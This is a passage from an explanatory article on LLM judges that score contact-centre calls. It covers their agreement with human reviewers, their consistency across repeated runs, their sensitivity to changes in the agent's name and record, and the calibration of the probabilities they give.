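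A judge model scores each finished conversation from 1 to 5 on three kinds of justice: interactional (how the agent treated the customer), procedural (how well the agent ran the process) and distributive (whether the remedy suited the harm). The AI agents scored highest on distributive justice, partly because they offered money early. In 92% of conversations, Qwen3-32B made its first offer in its opening turn, when the customer had revealed less than a fifth of the relevant facts.

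Three people scored 200 of the conversations to check the judges. The researchers measured agreement with Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two raters rank the conversations. They then compared five candidate judges with the combined human ratings. The last column shows each judge's average error over the three kinds of justice.

| Rater | Interactional | Procedural | Distributive | Average error, in points |
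|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of people, mean | 0.808 | 0.825 | 0.772 | not reported |
| GPT-5 | 0.831 | 0.813 | 0.789 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.866 | 0.778 | 0.766 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.839 | 0.787 | 0.735 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.778 | 0.761 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.795 | 0.764 | 0.738 | 0.67 |

People agreed well here, but these figures aren't comparable with the kappas above, because a Spearman correlation ignores differences in how strict raters are. The conversations also came from agents of very different ability, which makes them easier to rank than the calls of a trained team. As in the empathy study, the researchers compared the judges with several people's combined ratings, which gives the judges an advantage over a single person.

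The five judges have similar correlations, but Llama and Qwen were off by two thirds of a point on average, compared with less than half a point for the others. Both tend to be lenient. On the same set of conversations with GPT-5 as the agent, Qwen gave an average score of 4.48, while another judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave 3.64. If the pass mark were 4, a typical conversation could pass with Qwen as the judge and fail with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

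In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) found the same gap between ranking and scoring. They had 54 models compare answers with a correct reference. Thirty-six correlated strongly with human ratings, but only 27 also reached the level of agreement that people had with each other. A centre can use a lenient judge that ranks calls well if it only needs scores to choose calls for coaching, but not if it pays bonuses for scores above a threshold.

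Ng and colleagues also tested four judges for bias towards agents built on their own model family, and all four showed it. The effect was smallest for GPT-5, at 0.09 standard deviations, and largest for Llama, at 0.27. This bias doesn't arise with human agents, but a centre that also scores AI agents should probably use a judge from a different developer than the agents' model.

### When "as good as a human" is a low bar

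In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), researchers used a model to label a type of information only if the model's agreement with the human answers came within 0.05 of the agreement between two people. They fixed this rule before looking at the results, which is good practice. But if the rule were applied to the French supervisors' ratings, a judge with a kappa of 0.03 on active listening would qualify. The rule needs a minimum level of human agreement, below which the centre would rewrite the question instead of automating it.

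A model judge's agreement with a person can also mean little, even when it exceeds the agreement between two people. In *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), a test of AI assistants for transit kiosks, the judge's weighted kappa with the paper's author was 0.53, while the author's kappa with a second person was only 0.25. The judge's scores probably reflected the standard of the author, who designed the test. A company may want a judge that matches its head of QA in this way, but such a match isn't evidence that other reviewers would accept the scores.

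### Giving a judge the same item again

A judge model can also give different answers to the same question. Its temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses words. At zero it always chooses the most likely next word, although small computational differences can still change an answer. At higher settings, the answer to a borderline question may change from run to run. If a judge has a 55% chance of answering "yes" each time, two runs will disagree about half the time. At temperature zero the same judge would nearly always answer "yes", so its answers would be more consistent but no more accurate.

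In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024), repeated runs of the same model, either GPT-3 or PaLM 2, agreed with each other far more than human annotators did. The human figure measures agreement between different people, so a fairer comparison is with one person rating the same argument twice.

The newer studies of empathy and complaints leave this question mostly open. Kumar and colleagues set the temperature to zero and collected one rating per model for each question. Ng and colleagues repeated 100 scenarios five times at the level of whole simulations, so both the conversation and its score could change. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent, the average score stayed between 3.49 and 3.64, with a standard deviation of 0.06. That sounds very stable, but averaging over 100 conversations hides most of the variation. If the changes were independent, the standard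 deviation for a single scenario would be about

$$0.06 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.6$$

points on a five-point scale. Some of that comes from the conversations themselves, and five runs give only a rough estimate. Still, a stable monthly average is no guarantee that one agent's score on one call would survive a second run.

The empathy paper reports Gemini's agreement with the experts twice, apparently with the same type of prompt, and the two sets of figures differ by 0.09 on average. For unsolicited advice, kappa is 0.66 in the main results and 0.47 in the supplement. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it names a preview release of Gemini in one place and an experimental release in another. If a change of release was the cause, a contact centre's scores could shift in the same way after a model update it didn't request.

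Other judges changed less between versions. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on conversations with a telecom company's AI voice agent. The two models' scores were close on most measures, but both models rated the user's experience higher than people did and recorded far fewer safety problems. A centre that compared its new judge only with its old one would have missed these differences from human ratings.

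Running the same few hundred calls through the judge twice, and again after every update, would be a simple precaution. It would also help with bias tests, since some answers change even when the input doesn't. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues include an unchanged-input baseline in their bias tests.

### Using reviewers to correct the judge

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes having a model score everything while people keep scoring a random sample, then using those scores to correct the model's results. Companies often justify replacing human reviewers by showing once that a model agrees with them well enough. Kim objects that this discards the human ratings just when they become useful.

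Take an invented example in which a judge scores 2,000 calls for empathy and passes 1,640 of them, or 82%. Reviewers score a random 200 of the calls without seeing its answers:

| | Reviewer passes | Reviewer fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 132 | 28 | 160 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 32 | 40 |

Reviewers passed 82.5% of the calls that the judge passed and 20% of those it failed. Applying these rates to all 2,000 calls gives a corrected pass rate of

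$$\frac{1640 \times 0.825 + 360 \times 0.20}{2000} \approx 71\%$$

The judge's own figure was about 11 points too high. Having it score two million calls instead would have made the figure more precise without correcting that error.

The reviewers' sample alone would have given 70%, so the judge may seem to add nothing. What it adds is precision, and how much depends on R², the share of the variation in reviewers' answers that the judge's answers predict. Here R² is about 0.30, although the judge's kappa is a respectable 0.53. With $N$ calls scored by the judge and $n$ of them also by reviewers, Kim's formula gives the number of human reviews that would be equally precise on their own:

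$$n^* = \frac{N}{1 + \frac{N-n}{n}(1-R^2)} = \frac{2000}{1 + 9 \times 0.70} \approx 274$$

The judge therefore saves 74 of 274 reviews. With an R² of 0.30, the saving couldn't exceed 30%, however many calls the judge scored. A better judge saves much more. Kim calculates that at an R² of 0.70, 65 human reviews and 2,000 model scores are equivalent to 200 human reviews alone. A useless judge would save nothing, but it wouldn't distort the result, because the sample is random.

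Human review is most useful where the judge is weakest. In Kim's example, one group of 500 items has an R² of 0.8 and another group of 500 has an R² of 0.3. The cheapest design has people review 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second. On a scorecard, that would mean fewer human checks of the greeting and more of empathy. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) gives a good example of how to collect the ratings. Its three raters scored five practice sessions independently, discussed their disagreements and then scored 209 sessions without seeing the judge's scores.

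The method treats the reviewers' answers as correct, and Kim acknowledges that it can't fix inconsistent human ratings. For a question like active listening, where the supervisors' kappa was about 0.1, the corrected pass rate would depend heavily on who reviewed the sample.

It also corrects only averages, not individual scores. The reviewers in the example disagreed with 28 of the judge's 160 passes, but the correction can't show which of the 1,800 unreviewed calls were also wrongly passed. If 50 agents took the 2,000 calls, the reviewed sample contains about four calls per agent. The 200 reviewed calls are enough to report the centre's empathy rate to within five or six points, but four calls are far too few to correct the score that decides one agent's bonus.

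## Testing for bias by changing the agent's name, record or style

Random scoring errors partly cancel out over a year of calls, but errors that depend on an agent's name or accent repeatedly affect the same people. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues looked for such errors by giving judge models several versions of the same call that differed only in something that shouldn't affect the score. They tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts from 12 kinds of business.

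They varied 13 features, which they call dimensions, in three groups:

- Identity: the agent's gender, ethnicity, religion or disability.
- Context: the agent's past QA scores, earlier coaching notes, the agent's role and experience, the customer's status, and incidental details such as the weather.
- Style: how direct, polite, formal or emotional the agent sounds.

### Making the altered calls

GPT-4o read each transcript and marked the lines that revealed something about the agent. A language model then rewrote only those lines. In one example, "monica" became "dmitri volkov", and in another, the customer's "sir" became "ma'am". To suggest a disability, the model added new lines, such as the agent mentioning that they use a screen reader. A header above the transcript gave context, for example that the agent's last ten QA scores had risen from 65 to 80.

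For ethnicity and religion, the researchers altered calls in two ways. They either changed only the agent's name or also added linguistic cues, such as "Gracias" or "Inshallah".

Claude 4 Sonnet then checked whether each rewritten transcript kept its original meaning. It rejected 16% of the ethnicity versions and 20% of the religion versions that used linguistic cues, but almost none of the name swaps. Human auditors rejected about 2% of the versions with cues.

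Even so, some of the printed examples change what happens in the call. In one, a customer wants to recover a payment that apparently went to a scammer. In the version meant to suggest a white American agent, the agent says "howdy folks" and calls the scam "a real 'a dime a dozen' story these days". If a judge gives her a lower score for this, the score may reflect the callous remark rather than bias.

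The printed disability example has a similar problem. The agent explains that background noise makes it hard to catch everything, and the customer replies sympathetically. This exchange adds evidence of rapport that the original call didn't contain, so name swaps are a much cleaner test.

The judges received an evidence-first prompt like the one in the 2024 Observe.AI test, but also had to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. In separate requests, they wrote coaching notes on the agent's strengths and areas for improvement, each with a score out of 100.

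The paper's 30 scorecard questions are six questions, each worded five ways. They ask whether the customer had a positive experience, and whether the agent avoided helping, resolved the issue, listened actively, matched the customer's tone, or disclosed the customer's personal details first.

### Flip rate and score difference

The flip rate is the share of yes/no answers that change between two versions of a call:

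$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{pairs of versions with different answers}}{\text{all pairs of versions}}$$

The mean absolute score difference does the same for scores. It is the average gap between the two versions' scores, ignoring which one is higher:

$$\text{mean absolute score difference} = \frac{\text{sum of } |s_1 - s_2| \text{ over all pairs}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

Here is an invented example with four calls. The figures in brackets are the judge's confidence.

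| Call | Agent named Emily | Agent named Michael | Flip? | Difference in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes (90) | Yes (84) | No | 6 |
| 2 | Yes (70) | No (70) | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | No (60) | Yes (72) | Yes | 12 |
| 4 | No (80) | No (78) | No | 2 |

Two of the four answers flip, so the flip rate is 50%. The mean absolute difference in confidence is 20/4 = 5 points. The judge reversed its answer on the second call but was equally confident both times, so that call contributes nothing to the difference. The score difference is therefore easier to interpret for coaching scores than for confidence.

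Some dimensions have more than two versions. The six ethnicities, for example, make 15 pairs per call. If one name gets a different answer from the other five, 5 of the 15 pairs flip, and if the names split evenly, three against three, 9 pairs flip. A flip rate of 6% for ethnicity would therefore mean that 10% to 18% of calls get a different answer for at least one name.

### What changed the answers

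Flip rates averaged over all the dimensions ranged from 5.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. The next table shows averages over models instead. Its last column comes from a second test, in which eight of the models scored 1,200 synthetic transcripts.

| What differed between versions | Flip rate, real calls | Points above the 3.80% baseline | Flip rate, synthetic calls |
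|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 6.78% | 2.98 | 6.42% |
| Ethnicity, name only | 6.02% | 2.22 | 5.73% |
| Ethnicity, name and linguistic cues | 9.71% | 5.91 | 7.65% |
| Religion, name only | 6.25% | 2.45 | 5.37% |
| Religion, name and linguistic cues | 9.24% | 5.44 | 6.36% |
| Past QA scores | 9.00% | 5.20 | 5.54% |
| Earlier coaching notes | 16.44% | 12.64 | 12.29% |
| Customer's status | 9.64% | 5.84 | 5.88% |
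| Directness | 7.63% | 3.83 | 9.07% |
| Politeness | 6.93% | 3.13 | 7.74% |
| Formality | 7.07% | 3.27 | 10.94% |
| Intensity of empathy | 7.85% | 4.05 | 9.64% |

Earlier coaching notes had the largest effect. The judge's score for areas of improvement differed by an average of 25.6 points out of 100 between glowing and critical notes. The difference was 10.2 points for Claude 4 Sonnet and 36.6 for Amazon's Nova Micro. Past QA scores shifted the same score by 14.9 points. This looks like the anchoring that Kapetanovic and colleagues found when they told judges a text's earlier score.

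A contact centre can prevent this by leaving the agent's record out of the prompt. The judge can score whether an agent listened today without last month's notes. To see whether the agent has improved, a supervisor can compare two scores that the judge produced separately.

Names are also easy to mask, since privacy software already removes many of them. But masking names won't remove "sir" and "ma'am", and hiding a dialect would require rewriting what the agent said.

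### What the baseline measures

The 3.80% baseline, labelled "Robustness" in the paper's main table, is how often a judge changes its answer when it scores the same transcript again with the same prompt and settings. Every average flip rate in the table is higher, but the rates for changing only the name are higher by just two or three percentage points.

Results also varied widely between models. DeepSeek-R1 had a flip rate of 10.88% and a baseline of 9.00%, so the alterations added less than two percentage points. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the most consistent model overall, the rate rose by about four points, from 1.33% to 5.41%. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a baseline of zero and a flip rate of 10.57%, and the researchers describe models like this as "deterministic but biased".

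That description of Haiku may be unfair. The researchers ran most models at temperature zero, so a baseline of zero is unsurprising. But almost any change to the text can flip a borderline answer. A better baseline would include a harmless edit, such as changing the agent's name from Emily to Claire. If that flips 5% of answers, a 6% flip rate for gender is not very alarming.

The incidental details in the context group, such as that the call took place at 3 PM on a rainy day, come close to such a placebo. On the synthetic calls, they flipped 6.92% of answers, more than gender, ethnic names or religious names did. On the real calls, they moved the judges' confidence by 4.84 points, compared with 4.12 for gender and 4.65 for ethnic names. The comparison isn't perfect, because these details add a header and a name swap doesn't, but it suggests that much of what looks like bias about names is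 sensitivity to any change.

The samples also seem to be smaller than the reported number of transcripts suggests. Many of the individual models' flip rates for formality, such as 1.65%, 4.96% and 12.40%, are multiples of 1/121 after rounding, so each rate probably comes from 121 comparisons. With a sample that small, a model with a true flip rate of 7% could easily have a measured rate anywhere from 2% to 12%. The averages over 18 models are more reliable, but rankings of individual models on a single dimension mean little.

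### Which way the answers change

A flip rate doesn't show who benefits. Suppose two judges each score 1,000 calls twice, once with a woman's name for the agent and once with a man's, and each judge changes 60 answers:

| | Only the man's version passes | Only the woman's version passes | Flip rate | Effect on women's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 50 | 10 | 6% | 4 points lower than men's |
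| Judge B | 30 | 30 | 6% | None |

Judge A discriminates against women. Judge B's erratic verdicts can harm individual agents, but they don't disadvantage either group. If each flip were equally likely to go in either direction, the gap between the two counts would rarely exceed about 15, so Judge A's gap of 40 would be strong evidence of bias.

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues don't report these directions. They give an example of a call that received opposite verdicts under a woman's and a man's name, but one call can't establish a pattern. The mean absolute score difference doesn't show direction either. The results therefore show that irrelevant details affect the judgments, but not whether the judges treat women, Muslims or disabled agents worse. The researchers could calculate the signed differences from the answers they already have.

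The anchoring results have the same gap. Critical coaching notes probably lower an agent's score and glowing ones raise it, but the published figures would look the same if the judges overcorrected and scored agents with bad records too leniently.

*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) shows how to report the direction of a bias. Its author had Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon score human-written texts under different author labels, with 152 repetitions for each combination of text and label. Texts labelled "Chen" scored about 0.05 lower than the same texts labelled "Sergey", a difference the author calls borderline visible.

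An average difference of 0.05 could reflect a large drop for a few texts, because the marks were coarse. Claude gave one of just three marks, 3.5, 4.5 or 5.8, in 76% of its replies. The average would fall by 0.05 if one text in 26 dropped from 5.8 to 4.5 and the others stayed the same. A drop like that might matter to a contact-centre agent near the threshold for a bonus.

Small differences in averages can also hide many individual flips. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) replaced words such as "man" and "woman" with neutral ones and ran its judge model again. The new results correlated with the old ones at about 0.99, which is good evidence against a consistent gender bias in that judge. But the correlation compares overall results for 19 categories of language, so flips that cancelled out would barely lower it, and Judge B could pass this test.

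### When style is what the question asks about

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues count a flip as unfair when only the agent's style has changed. This is reasonable for judging whether the agent resolved the issue, because saying "sorry about that" instead of "I apologize for the inconvenience" doesn't affect whether the customer got a refund.

But four of the six questions are subjective, and some are partly about style. Under the sub-criteria for matching the customer's tone, the judge has to look for communication that felt "robotic, scripted, or overly formal". In one altered call the agent begins with "Greetings, I would be delighted to assist you." A judge that passes the original and fails this version is following the scorecard, but the study would count the flip as a fault.

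The conflict is even clearer for active listening, where one sub-criterion requires the agent to say explicitly that she is ready to help. In the original call, the agent says she will be "more than glad to help" before asking for a phone number. The "completely unemotional" version keeps only the request for the number, so it removes the evidence required for a "yes".

The researchers partly recognise this. They write that empathy might legitimately affect coaching feedback but shouldn't affect an answer about whether the agent resolved the issue. However, they report one flip rate for each style dimension across all the questions. Separate rates for each question would be much more useful, because if changing the agent's politeness flips the answer about disclosing personal data, that is almost certainly an error, while a flip on tone may be correct.

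A low flip rate isn't always a good sign. The study describes the judges as unexpectedly robust to style, but a judge that never changed its answer about tone, however stiff or rude the agent became, would be useless for scoring tone. A contact centre still has to decide how much warmth to require. Agents express warmth differently across cultures, so a scorecard that requires one way of expressing it can be unfair even when the judge applies it perfectly.

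### Accuracy, model size and the synthetic calls

More accurate judges generally flipped less. Across the 11 models whose flip rates the researchers discuss in the text, the correlation between accuracy and flip rate is about −0.8, as one would expect if more of the answers are borderline for weaker models. The paper's abstract states that fairness doesn't track accuracy, based on four models with accuracies between 79% and 83% on the original calls but flip rates between 6.3% and 10.9%. This spread does show that accuracy alone can't predict the flip rate.

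Larger models also tended to flip less on the real calls. In Amazon's Nova family, the flip rate was about 10% to 11% for Micro, Lite and Pro, and 6.9% for Premier, the largest. This pattern did not appear in the synthetic calls. The last column below averages the published figures for all the dimensions.

| Model | Accuracy, real calls | Flip rate, real calls | Flip rate, synthetic calls |
|---|---|---|---|
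| Claude 4 Sonnet | 93.2% | 5.4% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 81.2% | 6.3% | 10.3% |
| Nova Pro | 79.1% | 9.9% | 7.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5% | 10.6% | 5.8% |
| Nova Lite | 80.1% | 10.8% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.9% | 13.0% | 9.1% |

The two models that were steadiest on real calls were the least steady on synthetic ones. On the synthetic calls, Haiku and Nova Lite were also steadier than Sonnet and Nova Pro, which are larger and more expensive. The paper doesn't discuss this reversal.

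The synthetic calls are about a quarter as long, averaging 655 tokens against 2,643, so each altered line makes up more of the conversation. That could explain why changes of style had a larger effect in them, but not why the models' ranking changed. A contact centre choosing a judge for its fairness should therefore run the test on its own calls.

Larger models can be biased in other settings too. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including gender and race, and found that strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of them.

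### Telling the judge to be fair

The researchers also gave eight models a prompt with explicit fairness rules. The models were to treat every transcript as anonymous and ignore the agent's identity, past record and style. The flip rate fell by an average of 2.4 points. It fell most for Llama 4 Maverick, by 4.2 points, and rose slightly for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The paper calls these improvements modest, which is fair for most of the models. But Claude 4 Sonnet's flip rate fell by 2.47 percentage points from only 5.41%, so the prompt removed almost half of its flips.

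The fairness rules alone may not explain this, because the new prompt also changed the task. It asks for the answer before the evidence, instead of the other way round, and tells the judge to answer "no" whenever the transcript lacks explicit evidence. A judge that answers "no" more often will tend to flip less, and one that always answers "no" will never flip. The paper doesn't report accuracy with the new prompt, so the judges may have become more consistent partly by becoming harsher.

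The rule about style creates another problem, since the judge can't ignore an agent's tone and also decide whether it matched the customer's. The fairness prompt for coaching notes also had an advantage that it wouldn't have in practice, where agents' speech varies in ways that no prompt can list. It lists "God bless", "Insha'Allah" and a loading screen reader as things to disregard, and the researchers had inserted the same kinds of phrases into the calls.

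A few lines of instructions against bias are easy to add, so they are worth trying. But removing names and past records from the prompt is a safer way to prevent bias from those two sources, because the judge can't be influenced by information it doesn't see.

### The same biases in human reviewers

Human reviewers are biased too. Unlike a judge model, they often hear the agent's voice, and in a small centre they may know her. The telephone triage assessors' "similar-to-me" bias is one example. The evidence on anchoring is better, though it comes from performance appraisals in other workplaces.

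*Designing to Debias* (2020) describes a survey experiment with 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom. An employee's rating from the previous year influenced the new one, regardless of actual performance. The effect was smaller with a technique called "consider the opposite", in which people think of reasons their first judgement might be wrong.

Some people are more anchored by first impressions than others. Heslin, in *The Effect of Implicit Person Theory on Performance Appraisals*, distinguishes managers who think people can change from those who think character is fixed. First impressions did not anchor the judgements of managers who believed in change. Training to persuade the other managers that people can change made them more willing to acknowledge an employee's improvement, and their new beliefs lasted over the six weeks of the study.

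Removing one source of anchoring may not be enough to remove bias. *Can gender and race dynamics in performance appraisals be disrupted?*, by Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal, studied a multinational financial firm where managers normally saw employees' self-ratings before giving their own. These self-ratings differed by gender. According to Harvard Kennedy School, a software fault hid them from managers in 2016, creating a natural experiment. Race and gender patterns in managers' ratings persisted that year, possibly in part because managers could still look up earlier years' ratings.

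None of this shows whether replacing human reviewers with a model would make a contact centre's scoring fairer or less fair. No study seems to have given the same altered service calls to both people and models. In the test by Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, people labelled only the original transcripts, so the models' flip rates of 6% for names and 16% for coaching notes can't be compared with a human rate. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) comes closer, because it collects ratings of personas from both people and models and includes a test that swaps names and pronouns, but it isn't about customer service.

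A fair comparison with people would need a different design, because a reviewer who scored the same call twice, first with Emily and then with Michael, would probably notice. Each reviewer should see only one version, chosen at random, and the researchers would compare the pass rates of the two groups. If about 70% of calls pass, reliably detecting a four-point gap would take roughly 2,000 reviews of each version. That is a lot for a research team, but a large contact centre could spread the reviews over its normal QA work on chats, where changing a name is easy. It could then run the same chats through its judge model and compare the model's signed difference in pass rates with the reviewers'.

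## Judges that attach a probability to each answer

A judge model that makes mistakes can still be useful if the contact centre can tell which answers to doubt, because reviewers can then check only those. One way to identify them is to have the judge attach a probability to each answer, which works only if wrong answers tend to get lower probabilities than right ones.

### Calibration and ranking

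If a calibrated judge attaches a probability of 95% to each of 100 answers, about 95 of them are right. If only 85 are right, the judge is overconfident by 10 percentage points, and a centre that planned for 5 errors has 15.

Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers with similar probabilities, find the gap between accuracy and average probability in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

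$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{probability}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. If the same judge attaches 60% to another 100 answers and 58 of them are right, the two gaps are 0.10 and 0.02, so the calibration error is 0.06.

Ranking is separate from calibration and is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A judge whose probabilities carry no information scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The judge in the example scores 0.67. If it had attached 85% and 58% to the same answers, its calibration error would be zero, but its AUROC would still be 0.67. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, point out that AUROC stays the same under any adjustment that keeps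 the answers in the same order.

A centre needs good ranking to choose which answers to review, and good calibration to estimate how many errors remain in the rest.

### Computed and written probabilities

A language model generates text by computing a probability for every word or part of a word that could come next. If the permitted answers are "yes" and "no", a program can read those two probabilities and rescale them so that they add up to 100%. For example, if the model gives 72% to "yes", 8% to "no" and 20% to everything else, the rescaled probabilities are 90% for "yes" and 10% for "no".

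The other common method is to ask the model to state its confidence in writing. The model generates this number like the rest of its text, so it need not match the computed probability. In the tests by Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, the confidence scores that shifted with an agent's identity were written by the model in this way.

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on 14 judge models, which had to pick the correct one of two answers to hard questions. They also tested a third method, which asks the model ten times and uses the share of replies that match the majority as its confidence. Computing the probability did not eliminate overconfidence. GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.39 for written confidence, 0.45 for computed probabilities and 0.47 for repeated votes.

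The table shows results for written confidence. The last column adds the first two, which gives the model's average confidence if it was overconfident at every level.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, in points | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 12 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 47 | 89% |
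| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 74 | 95% |

Most of these models apparently gave their answers a probability of about 90%, whether they were right three quarters of the time or less than half. The worst figures probably exaggerate the problem, because guessing between two answers should give 50% accuracy. An accuracy of 20% suggests that the scoring also counted other things as errors, such as ties or choices that changed with the order of the answers. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

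### Decision models on Dialpad's calls

In September 2026 TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that answers questions about a text but writes no text of its own. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, describes three kinds of question it accepts: yes/no, a choice from a list, and a score on a scale. For each question Jev returns numbers, including probabilities. It answers all the questions in a request in parallel, so it could fill in a whole scorecard in one pass over the transcript. Google, OpenAI and others now sell similar products, now known as decision models. These models give no rationale for their scores, so an agent who wants to dispute one has only the numbers to work from.

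Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) compared nine decision models with thirteen generative ones (ordinary language models that write text) in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification*. The researchers work at Dialpad, which sells contact-centre software, and used the company's own data. They gave the models no examples or extra training.

Two of the tasks resemble a scorecard. The QA task has 1,036 questions about service quality in 187 calls, and the procedural task has 2,938 questions about specific steps in 263 calls.

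| Model | Type | QA: accuracy | QA: macro F1 | Steps: accuracy | Steps: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | Generative | 88.1% | 88.1% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| Clef | Decision | 87.5% | 87.5% | 84.8% | 76.3% |
| OpenJev | Decision | 87.3% | 87.0% | 86.6% | 82.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna-Decisions | Decision | 87.0% | 86.8% | 85.4% | 82.2% |
| Jev | Decision | 86.6% | 86.5% | 87.1% | 83.1% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Generative | 86.3% | 86.2% | 87.5% | 82.8% |
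| GPT-5.6-Luna | Generative | 85.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| Gemini-Decision-1 | Decision | 85.4% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 80.2% |
| Kev (a small model) | Decision | 81.5% | 81.1% | 82.7% | 77.4% |

A generative model came first on both tasks, but the best decision model was less than a point behind each time. With 1,036 questions, the margin of error is at least two points, so the top of the QA ranking is effectively a tie. Jev costs $0.09 per 1,000 requests, compared with $1.73 for Gemini-3.8-Flash, a generative model that did no better than Jev on either task.

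Accuracy here is measured against labels that Dialpad already had on file, and the paper describes their annotation process as "undocumented". The labels could come from one reviewer per call, from several, or from older software. An accuracy of 88% is therefore agreement with labels of unknown quality, and any errors in them would keep even a perfect judge below 100%.

In the procedural results, the models also differ more than their accuracies suggest. Accuracy and macro F1 together imply that the rarer answer made up between 22% and 28% of the labels, so a judge that always gave the common answer would be right at least 72% of the time. They also imply that Clef found at most about 57% of the rarer answers, while GPT-5.6-Luna found at least 79%, although their accuracies differ by only two points. If the rarer answer is "no", as one would expect for required steps, Clef missed over two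 fifths of the failures.

The study also includes two tasks on judging AI agents' conversations and AI-written summaries. The reference answers for these tasks come from two stronger models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results measure how closely cheap judges agree with expensive ones, not with people.

### What a probability of 0.9 is worth

On the six tasks that didn't involve judging AI, the seven larger decision models' probabilities had AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.92, so they ranked answers moderately to very well. Laskar and colleagues report that, on the two scorecard tasks, Jev, OpenJev and Clef were right on 91% to 96% of the answers to which they gave a probability of at least 0.9.

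How much reviewing this saves depends on how many answers reach a probability of 0.9. For four of the five best decision models, only 14% to 28% of answers reached it when the models had to choose a call's outcome from 30 labels. On medical exam questions, the share was 53% (Madrid-García, 2026, *Jev in Medicine*). Yes/no questions are easier, but a judge's overall accuracy still limits how many answers can reach 0.9. If a judge is right on 87% of all its answers, on 94% of those at 0.9 or above, and on at least half of the rest, then at most 84% of its answers can reach 0.9.

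These figures don't show that the models are calibrated. Suppose a judge gives 500 answers a probability of at least 0.9, and 93% of them are right. The judge is well calibrated in this range if the average probability of those answers is 0.93, but overconfident if it is 0.99, because it should then have made only five errors instead of 35. The Dialpad paper reports neither the average nor a calibration error, and accuracy above 0.9 can't show whether lower probabilities are calibrated. The paper's results do show miscalibration on call outcomes, where GPT-6-Luna-Decisions gave 44% of its answers a probability of at least 0.9, but only 75% of those were right.

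Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, measured Jev's calibration on public datasets. When Jev chose from a list, its calibration error was only 0.028 over about 280,000 answers. It was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets, usually slightly, and most overconfident where it was least accurate. On single yes/no questions, it underestimated the probability of "yes", giving it 47% on average when 52% of the true answers were "yes".

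Jev did much worse when one request contained many yes/no questions about rare things, such as eight kinds of unfair contract term. It gave "yes" an average probability of 21%, but the true answer was "yes" 4% of the time. A scorecard that asks about several rare failures is similar, so it could produce many false flags.

Changing the threshold can help, since software normally treats any probability above 0.5 as a "yes". Saha (2026) warns against using this default unchecked in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*. Deußer and colleagues used 1,000 labelled examples to choose separate thresholds for the contract questions, which raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.75. A new threshold made no difference on a dataset of German consumer contracts, where Jev ranked the clauses less well.

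It is also possible to adjust the probabilities themselves. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every answer by the same number $T$:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of $T = 2$, a probability of 95% becomes 81% and 60% becomes 55%. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) found that Jev was right on 97.5% of the answers to which it gave a probability of 1.0, but on only 44% of those to which it gave a probability between 0.6 and 0.7. Choosing a temperature with just 50 labelled messages cut the calibration error by a third.

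The right adjustment for one task can be wrong for another. Afrin and Shihab found that a common adjustment fitted on one task did harm in 34% of cases when used on another. Temperature scaling with only 16 labelled examples from the new task did harm in 9%. A centre should therefore expect to check soft-skill questions separately from procedural ones, and again when it changes the scorecard.

### Sending low-probability answers to another judge

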